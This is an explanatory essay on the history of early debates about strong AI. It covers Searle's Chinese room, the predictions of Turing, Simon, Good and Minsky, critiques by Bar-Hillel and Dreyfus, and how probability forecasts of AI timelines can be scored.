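# Early debates about strong AI, and whether its prospects can be judged before the basic techniques exist

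## What is strong AI, and what were its basic techniques supposed to be?

Strong AI is machine intelligence that matches human intelligence in all areas. It was a founding goal of artificial intelligence, a field that took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people work on the problem for two months. They based the plan on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still described the ultimate aim as programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as people do.

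People have argued since the 1950s about when, if ever, researchers would build strong AI. Many of the doubters argued that nobody had yet discovered the basic techniques it would require.

### Two senses of "strong AI"

The phrase "strong AI" has two meanings. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, from "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things in the sense that people do. This philosophical meaning of strong AI has little to do with how capable a computer is. Searle's example was a set of programs from Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it.

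Searle countered this with a thought experiment, now known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. If the rules are good enough, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing the man lacks, so running a program can never be enough for understanding.

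Searle's argument sets no limit on how well a machine can perform. The man in the room answers perfectly, and a machine could do every intellectual job in the world while strong AI in Searle's sense remained false. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, and he held that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. His argument does not imply anything about when such machines might be built.

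In everyday use, "strong AI" describes what a machine can do. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), a digest of a magazine piece by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, defines it as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence". *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder 2005) quotes the same piece, in which Kurzweil contrasts strong AI with "narrow" AI, meaning machines that equal or beat people at specific tasks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* draws a related distinction between whether machines can think at all and whether they can reach the human level. Disputes over when strong AI will arrive concern the human level, so in them the term means human-level AI, a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

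People can choose different thresholds for strong AI. Most researchers now say "artificial general intelligence" instead of "strong AI", and Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* describes a five-step scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed for it in 2023. A "competent" system outperforms half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a "superhuman" one outperforms all of them. Years could separate these two steps, so a predicted date means little unless the forecaster says which step it is for.

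### What the early researchers had to work with

The first tool early researchers had was the stored-program computer. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained it to readers, most of whom had never seen one. The memory is a set of numbered boxes that hold numbers. A program is a list of orders, such as "add the contents of boxes 372 and 451 and put the sum in box 133". Another kind of order compares the numbers in two boxes and sends the machine to a different place in the list depending on which is larger. Since the numbers can stand for chess pieces, words or logical formulas, one machine can take on any task that somebody can spell out as orders.

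Spelling out the techniques was the difficulty from the start. In 1955, McCarthy and colleagues granted that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". McCarthy still held this view in 2007, and thought the computers of thirty years earlier would have been fast enough if people had known how to program them.

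One very general method, search, was available at once. A program that can generate and test candidate answers can work through them until one passes. To find a proof, the program tries the steps that the rules of logic allow, then the steps that each of those makes possible. To choose a chess move, it tries each legal move, each reply, and each answer to the reply, then gives the resulting positions a rough score (Shannon suggested nine points for a queen, five for a rook and so on). It then works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the machine, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score.

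The trouble is arithmetic. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves. Looking three moves ahead for each side means six half-moves, and

30 × 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 30⁶ = 729,000,000

lines of play. At a millionth of a second per line, which Shannon thought very optimistic, that takes about twelve minutes. Eight half-moves take a week. Ten take nearly nineteen years. Shannon counted roughly 10¹²⁰ variations for a whole game, a number far beyond any computer. This is the combinatorial explosion: with B choices at each step and a depth of D steps, the number of possibilities is B to the power D. Faster hardware barely dents it, since a machine 900 times as fast sees just one move further for each side. Writing in 1961, Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, imagined every particle in the galaxy wired into one parallel computer, and found that a full search of chess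 would still take impossibly long.

So the practical research aimed to reduce the amount of searching. A heuristic is any trick or rule of thumb that improves problem-solving, though Minsky said explicitly that a good one may sometimes fail. In chess, a program might look only at checks, captures and threats. If such rules leave five of 30 moves to consider at each turn, looking six half-moves ahead means examining 5⁶, or 15,625, lines. People evidently search selectively too. Shannon cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, considered 44 positions in all before choosing a move. The risk is that the rules can discard a winning move because it looks terrible, such as one that gives up a piece.

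Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built some of the first such programs, wrote in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975) that selectivity usually slows the branching without stopping it, so the explosion is "only postponed". The exceptions are problems for which the program has enough knowledge of the structure to replace search, though somebody has to supply that knowledge. For example, such a program can solve AX + B = CX + D by detecting the unwanted CX on the right, subtracting it from both sides, and continuing to the answer without a wrong turn.

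Programs of this sort belong to symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit symbols by written rules and was the leading approach from the 1950s to the 1980s. One of its early successes was the Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw. It proved 38 theorems from the opening of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Newell and Simon also gave the approach a theoretical basis by proposing that a physical system for storing and transforming symbols has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "sufficient" they meant that any such system, if large enough, could be organised to show intelligence of human scope. They presented this as a hypothesis to be tested by experiment, and thought the evidence so far favoured it.

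Neural networks were the other approach. A network consists of many simple units, each of which adds up the signals it receives and sends out its own. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network gives the right outputs for a set of examples, so nobody has to write rules for the task. McCarthy and colleagues included "neuron nets" on the Dartmouth agenda, citing partial results and calling for more theory. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, presented a small network of this type as a model of how the brain stores and uses information. Such systems could learn little from raw data. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recall that for decades engineers had to design by hand the stage that turned an image's pixels into features a learning program could use.

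### When is a technique "basic"?

The basic techniques for human-level AI are the methods from which people could build it with further work and more computing, but no new fundamental idea. Both parts of this definition are imprecise. "More computing" has to mean an amount that someone could actually assemble. Exhaustive search will eventually solve any problem that has a solution and a test for recognising it, which is why Minsky could call all such problems trivial "in one sense". If computing were unlimited, the basic technique for much intellectual work would have existed by 1950.

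The word "fundamental" is no easier to define. One example is alpha-beta pruning, a shortcut in chess search. Once a program finds a reply that makes a move worse than another move it already has, it stops examining that move. This saves a huge amount of work and never changes the value of the move the program chooses. Whether the shortcut counts as a new idea or a minor refinement is a matter of taste. McCarthy remarked, in a passage reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, that people play chess this way, but that Turing, Shannon and other early chess programmers failed to notice it.

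A method can also exist for years without anyone recognising that it is enough. In 1975 Newell and Simon reviewed two decades of chess programs and judged brute-force search much less promising than it had once seemed, though they admitted that no theory ruled it out. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by brute force; McCarthy puts the speed required at 200 million positions a second. The larger example is backpropagation, a procedure for training neural networks with many layers, which several researchers invented independently in the 1970s and 1980s. By the 1990s most of the machine-learning field had given up on it. It now trains the leading AI systems, after years of scaling (more computing, data and parameters with much the same method) and further inventions.

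It is just as easy to make the opposite error and expect too much of a technique because of its early success. Newell and Simon wrote in 1975 that if their hypothesis had limits, these "have not yet become apparent". MYCIN, a program of the same period, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood using rules that its builders had drawn from experts. McCarthy reports that, within its limits, it did better than medical students and practising doctors. But it had no representation of patients, hospitals, death, or events happening in sequence, and its users had to supply the common sense it lacked. Later programs built the same way disappointed their backers whenever a task required mechanisms that nobody knew how to write down. Nobody could have predicted from MYCIN's diagnostic record alone how far the approach could be extended.

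### Impossible, far off, or undatable

Doubters have made at least three separate claims about human-level AI, often together: that it is impossible, that it is far off, and that nobody can know when it will arrive.

If strong AI is impossible, no discovery of new techniques would help. One argument that it is impossible starts from theorems of the 1930s, which show that no algorithm can solve every problem in certain areas of mathematics. People regularly solve problems in those areas, so the physicist Roger Penrose argued that they must be doing something computers cannot. McCarthy replied that people cannot guarantee to solve every such problem either. He also lists two philosophers as opponents, saying that Hubert Dreyfus considers AI impossible and that Searle considers the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine incoherent. This overstates at least Searle's position, since Searle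 allowed in his 1980 paper that a machine with the causal powers of a brain could think.

People who call human-level AI far off accept that it can happen and are predicting when. Kurzweil recalls, in remarks collected on the LifeArchitect page *Ray Kurzweil*, that several hundred experts came to a conference at Stanford in 2000, and that about 80% of them expected machines to reach the human level but thought it would take a hundred years. The percentage comes from the memory of Kurzweil, who was arguing for his own forecast of 2029, but the experts' position is a familiar one.

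Another claim is that nobody can know the date. McCarthy wrote in 2007 that most AI researchers believe "new fundamental ideas are required", and that therefore no one can predict when human-level intelligence will arrive. Taken strictly, this is no reason to expect a long wait, since a missing idea might turn up next year. Yet people regularly use the same premise, that the methods are unknown, to argue "not for a very long time". That is a forecast, though a vague one, and people switch between it and the claim that the date is unpredictable without acknowledging the change.

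### What a probability forecast says

Probabilities make such statements less vague. A timeline forecast might give a 10% chance of human-level AI by 1970, 50% by 2000, and 80% by 2100, leaving 20% for later dates and for never. The probabilities never fall as the dates get later, since anything that has happened by 1970 has also happened by 2000. The year at which the probability reaches 50% is the forecaster's median. In this example, the forecaster thinks human-level AI is as likely as not to arrive by 2000, which is different from expecting it in that year. Someone who believes human-level AI is impossible gives 0% for every date, and someone who believes it is far off gives low probabilities for near dates.

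A single 10% forecast is hard to refute, because unlikely things do happen. What one can check is calibration: over many forecasts of 10%, about one in ten should come true. One can also score each forecast and average the results. The commonest rule goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950. Write p for the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is then

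(p − o)²

and lower is better. Human-level AI had not arrived by 1970 or by 2000, so the forecaster above scores 0.01 for the first date and 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.13. An enthusiast who had said 90% and 95% would average about 0.86. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25 whatever happens.

Under this rule, forecasters do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. The logarithmic score is a stricter alternative, with a penalty of −ln(p) when the event happens and −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't. Under that rule, anyone who calls an event impossible by giving it 0% receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

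Weather forecasters can collect hundreds of scores in a year. Human-level AI will arrive at most once, and scores on predictions for 1970 and 2000 are hardly independent, so forecasters in this field build a record slowly, mostly from smaller questions. Many early predictions also lacked probabilities. In 1957 Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. By 1967 a reader could tell that he had been wrong, but not how sure he had been. Someone who says only that nobody can know the date can't be scored at all, because they have given no probability.

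## What did the pioneers predict, and on what grounds?

Several founders of the field, including Simon, predicted what machines would do and by when. People have repeated these forecasts ever since, often without the reasons given for them.

### Turing's fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. He replaced it with the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting this right after five minutes of questions. The machine would therefore have to fool the interrogator about three times in ten, so *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala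 and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) summarises the forecast as a 30% pass rate by the year 2000. Guessing gives the interrogator a 50% chance, so a machine that meets the forecast may still be fairly easy to spot, and passing for human in a five-minute chat is much easier than reaching human-level AI.

Turing then estimated what the machine would need. Guesses at the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end, supposed that the higher kinds of thinking use only a small part of it, and settled on 10⁹ for the game, about half of what he reckoned the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to hold. Engineers could already manage 10⁷. Speed was no obstacle, since the parts of existing machines that corresponded to nerve cells ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. That left the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so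 he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". With no days off, the sum is

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 = 1,095,000,000

digits, just enough to fill the store.

This estimate covers writing time and assumes that the sixty programmers already know what to write, which nobody did. Turing wanted a quicker method, and proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that the child's mind would have "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again, much as evolution does but faster. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He did not know whether researchers should start by teaching a machine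 chess or by giving it good sense organs and teaching it English, and suggested trying both.

Turing was therefore predicting a date for a machine that nobody knew how to program. He could estimate its storage and speed, and he allowed fifty years for the rest. He admitted he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and wrote that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. He published the conjecture because he thought conjectures suggest useful lines of research. His friend Robin Gandy, whom Jack Copeland quotes in an introduction to Turing's paper, called the paper "propaganda" for taking the intelligence of computers seriously. Turing's hardware forecast held up. By 2000 the disk of an ordinary home computer held many times 10⁹ binary digits, but no program could yet pass the test.

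### Ten years from Pittsburgh

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, to an audience that used mathematics to help run organisations. The talk, co-written with Newell, was published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length. It argued that operations research could handle well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure, but that most executive decisions are not like that. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words, and no procedure will find them. Simon said, however, that research was now "dissolving the mystery" of how people solve such problems, and that he and Newell already had "the elements of a theory" of it.

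Four predictions followed, all for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

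Simon also made a much bigger claim in the lecture. He said that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. He gave no year for this, so the talk is not a dated forecast of human-level AI. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old forecasts back to their originals for the Open Philanthropy Project, finds it unclear what Simon meant, though the ten-year predictions in the same talk suggest that he was thinking of the next few decades.

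Simon said that successful programs were "still very few" and listed most of them. One had learned to tell an O from an A. Another designed small electric motors to customers' specifications. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music in a style similar to Palestrina's counterpoint, and a "competent judge" had told Simon that the result was aesthetically interesting. One program played a fair game of checkers, and several could play chess at a basic level. The best documented was the Logic Theorist. One of its proofs was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's, according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*. Its builders wrote up the proof with the program as a co-author, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* would not accept.

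Within a year they were more confident still, writing with Shaw that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the power needed to prove the theorem and write the music. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus collected this and similar statements in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) to compare them with what the programs had done since.

The forecast with the shortest deadline in Dreyfus's collection came from Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved theorems in elementary geometry. In 1960 Gelernter recalled that three years earlier most people had thought his geometry machine would not exist by then. Now, he wrote, "hardly an expert will contest" that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in another three years. The sceptics had been wrong about geometry, but that did not provide a method for number theory. The program's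 most admired result was a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, based on the triangle's congruence with its own mirror image. Dreyfus pointed out that Pappus had published the same proof around AD 300. The three years ended in 1963, and Dreyfus called this the first prediction in the field short enough to have already failed completely.

### Good's moving dates

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, forecast the arrival of a thinking machine four times in about a dozen years. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that such a brain would be built within a century, which he thought "odds on". Few of his contemporaries stated their uncertainty this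 carefully.

Good's reasons were mostly about components. The human cortex has billions of neurons, which counted against an early date. But electronic parts might be a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and designers could select intelligently, whereas evolution had been blind and wasteful. Good recognized that these points didn't explain how to build a brain, and suggested that engineers might copy its structure without understanding it. He thought wiring a machine partly at random might even solve some design problems "by simply evading them".

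In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) now gave a single year, 1978, and a cost of 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or roughly $50 million to $5 billion. He argued from evolution. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so he reasoned that most of the difficulty must lie in reaching the intelligence of a small lizard. Going from lizard to baby would cost many times more. A "further small percentage increase" would then produce a baby Newton, whom people could educate and set to designing a better machine. Good gave an error range for the cost but not for the year. He acknowledged that he might be wrong and that machines might hit a ceiling well below human talent, though he thought this unlikely.

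Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, considered a more capable machine, one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He gave no detailed design, but expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, so that its builders would not have to solve every problem of meaning themselves. Muehlhauser found that in 1970 Good put the date at "c. 1994 ± 10". The abstract of Good (1970), *Some future social repercussions of computers*, gives only "within a few decades".

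Good's 1965 forecast is consistent with his 1962 one, because a machine expected by 1978 is also expected by 2000. The clear slip came between 1962 and 1970, when his expected date moved sixteen years later. The 1965 forecast is also one of the few from the period that can be scored. "More probable than not" means a probability above 50%, and no such machine was built by 2000, so under Brier's rule the forecast scores worse than a flat 50% would have. The leading AI systems of 2026 are very large artificial neural networks, so in 1965 Good had roughly the right technique in view but was still decades off on the date.

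### Minsky's generation

Minsky's forecasts became more confident during the 1960s. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". In a panel discussion that year he also said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. If so, almost all that was missing was the right program, since the 704 was a 1950s computer millions of times slower than a 2015 smartphone. By 1967 he had dropped the "may" and was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". As evidence he cited machines that played games and learned to play them, handled abstract mathematical problems, and dealt with expressions in ordinary language.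 If a generation is 25 or 30 years, his prediction should have come true by the 1990s.

Minsky was sometimes more guarded. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes his view that it was "hard to say how close we are to this threshold", the threshold being the point at which machines would begin to show consciousness, intuition and intelligence.

### Two famous quotations

The most quoted early forecast is probably Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser quotes the surrounding passage, in which Simon was working out what jobs people would have in 1980. He relied on the economic doctrine of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can write ten reports in the time a person takes to write one, and dig two ditches in the time a person takes to dig one. The machine is better at both, but as long as machines are scarce,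 more gets done if they write reports and people dig ditches. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in handling rough physical surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving, and in services where customers want to deal with a human face to face.

Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. That is possible, but the passage supports it only weakly. Comparative advantage applies even when machines can do every job, and Simon used the word "technologically" to introduce the famous sentence and "economically" to introduce the jobs left to people. The context removes the suggestion that he expected mass unemployment by 1980, but he still made a claim about what machines would be able to do, and that claim was badly wrong.

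The other quotation is worse than incomplete. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quotes Minsky as predicting "with quiet certitude" that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist "in from three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months after it reached genius level its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this a little wishful and asked for 15 years. Armstrong and colleagues still cite the article as their example of the claim that AI is "just around the corner".

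Minsky denied having said it. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, according to histories of the field that Muehlhauser consulted, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". He recalled agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, so that record is weak evidence of what Minsky thought in 1970.

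The rest of the *Life* article gives better grounds for distrusting the Minsky quotation. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot, suitably equipped, could roam the moon for months without a signal from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. He also described watching it roll down a corridor at about four miles an hour, find a ramp, push it against a platform and drive up to dislodge a block. But Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said that the team had been switching computers throughout Darrach's visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". The quotation is therefore not reliable evidence of what Minsky believed. His printed forecast of 1967 is bold enough to use instead, and nobody disputes that he made it.

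### Why they expected it so soon

All of these people had recently seen programs prove theorems, learn checkers and compose counterpoint for the first time, all within about five years, and it was natural to expect as much again from the next five. Because of the combinatorial explosion, however, a quick first result gives little idea of how long the second will take. A 1982 *Fortune* article, which Muehlhauser quotes, uses the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating success with a simple system as the first step towards an intelligent machine.

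Dreyfus thought much of the optimism rested on a belief that hard tasks differ from easy ones only in degree, which would make it reasonable to extrapolate from simple tasks. The belief is plain in the original papers. Turing wrote that complaining of a machine's lack of varied behaviour amounts to complaining that its memory is small. Good put a lizard, a baby and Newton on one scale and estimated the intervals between them. On such a scale, the rate of progress so far could be used to predict when machines would reach a given level. But Good's own example is hard to fit on a single scale. He described the lizard as "totally unable to play draughts", and programs of 1962 could already play draughts, though none could run about and find its own food.

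A history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, again quoted by Muehlhauser, reports that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. Evidence against this was easy to find, since many brilliant chess players are otherwise unremarkable and many brilliant people play chess badly. Good noticed that much of what looks like imagination in chess is routine to a master. He wanted programs to play with the back-rank pieces shuffled, so that they could not win with memorised openings.

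Researchers did ask how they could make a machine think like a person when they did not know how people think. According to another history in Muehlhauser's survey, most at first thought this was a minor problem that would be solved within a few years. Simon and Newell thought they already had the beginnings of the answer. Turing and Good hoped that a learning machine would make a full answer unnecessary.

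Armstrong and colleagues judge that the Dartmouth proposal of 1955, though wildly inaccurate, would have looked at the time like the most reliable estimate available. The famous forecasts are not a fair sample of the field, however. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications give no view on how fast the field would progress, and doubters may have had less reason to write. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, was cautious. In 1960 he reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He allowed five years for developing a close partnership between people and computers and 15 for using it, then added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

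### How Simon's four predictions came out

All four predictions were due by November 1967, and none had come true. The chess prediction was the first to come true, about thirty years late, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. The victory also refuted the idea that chess held the core of intelligence, because Deep Blue was no use for anything else.

The prediction about psychology never came true as stated. Computer models became a standard tool for studying the mind, but most theories in psychology are still not programs or statements about programs. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), after the first programs Newell concentrated on the limitations and inflexibilities that kept them from growing into a general theory of the mind, and he was still working on this in the last decade of his life.

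Nobody can say exactly when the music prediction came true, because Simon and Newell named no critics and set no test. It was close to true by a lenient standard when Simon made it, given what the competent judge he cited had said about the ILLIAC. Whether it met a stricter standard, and when, depends on which critics count and how many have to agree.

The prediction about a theorem took longest to come true, at least if "important" has its usual meaning among mathematicians. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line",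 as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Simon had said a computer would "discover and prove" the theorem, and this one had been stated by Riemann, but with that reservation his prediction came true 59 years late.

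## Why did Dreyfus and other early critics think the methods were missing?

Simon, Minsky and Good had critics from the start, several of whom worked in computing. These critics mostly accepted that a machine might one day think, but they complained that programs had solved the easy part of each problem and that nobody had a method for the rest. In 1965 Dreyfus turned this complaint into a general argument about what digital computers could do.

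### Doubts inside computing

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, thought that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation. By the end of 1958 the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers and cost about three million dollars a year. Bar-Hillel toured nearly all the major American centres that autumn. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he reported that quick early progress had persuaded many researchers that a working system was close. He wrote that they had solved many problems, "but just the simplest ones".

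An appendix to the survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel 1960), uses some arithmetic to explain why the progress looked better than it was. Suppose a Russian sentence has twenty words, and a dictionary offers more than one English rendering for most of them. The possible combinations run to thousands or tens of thousands. A program that settles sixteen of the words, and leaves three renderings for each of the other four, cuts this to

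3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

The four leftover words are the hard ones, so comparing the two totals makes the job look nearly done when it isn't. Bar-Hillel called this mistake the "80% fallacy", a name he borrowed. He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few percent to be impossible.

Bar-Hillel's best-known example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who finds his lost toy box. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and readers choose the enclosure at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. No translation program of the time had access to that knowledge. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, thought that the meaning of any word could be settled by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel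 answered that this works only for intelligent readers, who already know a great deal about the world.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that somebody could give the machine this knowledge too. He called the idea "utterly chimerical", since it would take a universal encyclopedia, and even that would leave things out. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for a program that would do the same.

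In *Human Translateability Test*, Ellis (1959) tried Bar-Hillel's sentence, without the story, and "The inkstand was in the pen" on four British and four American listeners. Their responses included "It doesn't make sense" and a question about whether "pen" meant a penitentiary. So people can find the bare sentence puzzling too, but Bar-Hillel's claim was about the sentence with the story.

Bar-Hillel overreached when he wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" could pick the right meaning, because his only evidence was that nobody had proposed one. But in an earlier version of the argument, he listed "machines that will learn to translate" among the basic problems worth studying (Bar-Hillel, 1959), and in a passage that Dreyfus quotes, he ruled out consistently good translation only for machines that could not learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word". For practical purposes, he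 wanted machines to produce drafts for human editors. Oettinger (1963), who had built a pioneering mechanical dictionary, agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique.

Shannon, who had explained computer chess in 1950, had doubts about the machines themselves. At a 1961 panel discussion quoted by Muehlhauser, he agreed that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it exactly. But he said the imitation would probably be very slow, and somebody would first have to describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could do. He also noted that one wrong connection will usually make a computer malfunction, while a brain keeps working with many faulty parts. A computer does one small operation at a time, while a large fraction of the brain's neurons are active at once. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation "may require a different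 type of computer than any we have today", in which no component would have a simple job that anyone could describe.

Shannon thought such a computer might be very hard to invent, and he did not say how long it would take. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular in that time from simulated networks of neurons unless neurophysiology had a breakthrough. Those networks had a few thousand units at best. He estimated that the brain had about ten billion neurons, and nobody would have known how to connect that many. He also warned that forecasters work from past trends and "cannot foresee the great and sudden mutations in scientific evolution".

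John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, spoke at the same 1961 discussion and was a little more sceptical than Shannon. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false", because it relied on the computers of the day and on practices already going out of date. Pierce said he was "not at all converted". Minsky then offered to bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. "How long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked. "Will I live so long?" Minsky could never lose the bet because he had named no date, and Pierce did not offer one either. Pierce ended by quoting the head of NASA, who had said on television that the agency had a step-by-step programme "in which each step is based on the next".

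The librarian Mortimer Taube attacked the field in a 1961 book, with weaker arguments. One started from Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He also argued that translation needs intuition, which computers lack. Muehlhauser, who stopped reading after four chapters, objects that if brains can be intelligent without violating Gödel's theorem, machines might be too, and that Taube gives little reason to think a computer couldn't have something like intuition.

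### Early success, then stagnation

Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and wrote "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He complained that philosophers were discussing whether a perfect robot would really be thinking, as if somebody had already built one. He asked how far anyone could program a digital computer to do simple things that children do, such as playing games, reading sentences and recognising patterns.

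Dreyfus saw the same course of events in four fields. In game playing, Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion, but chess programs did badly. A program at Los Alamos had played legal but poor chess on a six-by-six board, and nine years later the only improvement Dreyfus could find was that programs played poor chess on a full board. A ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves.

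The same three men followed the Logic Theorist with the General Problem Solver (GPS), which compared its current position with its goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. It could solve the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. In 1962, however, Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs were still at least partly unsolved. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, and the researchers had mainly learned how complicated syntax and meaning are.

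In pattern recognition, programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn to recognise hand-printed letters. But in a survey that Dreyfus quotes, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser pointed out that a person had to tell the machine which features to look for. No program could generate useful features of its own, and they wrote that they could "barely guess" how to overcome this.

Less than ten years of slow progress is weak evidence for a permanent limit. Dreyfus asked whether progress was getting harder, as acceleration does near the speed of light, or whether the researchers' approach could not reach the goal. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the field's first anthology, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, Dreyfus wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress towards a flight to the moon. He was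 still making this point in 2012 in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, where he credited Bar-Hillel with the idea behind the title.

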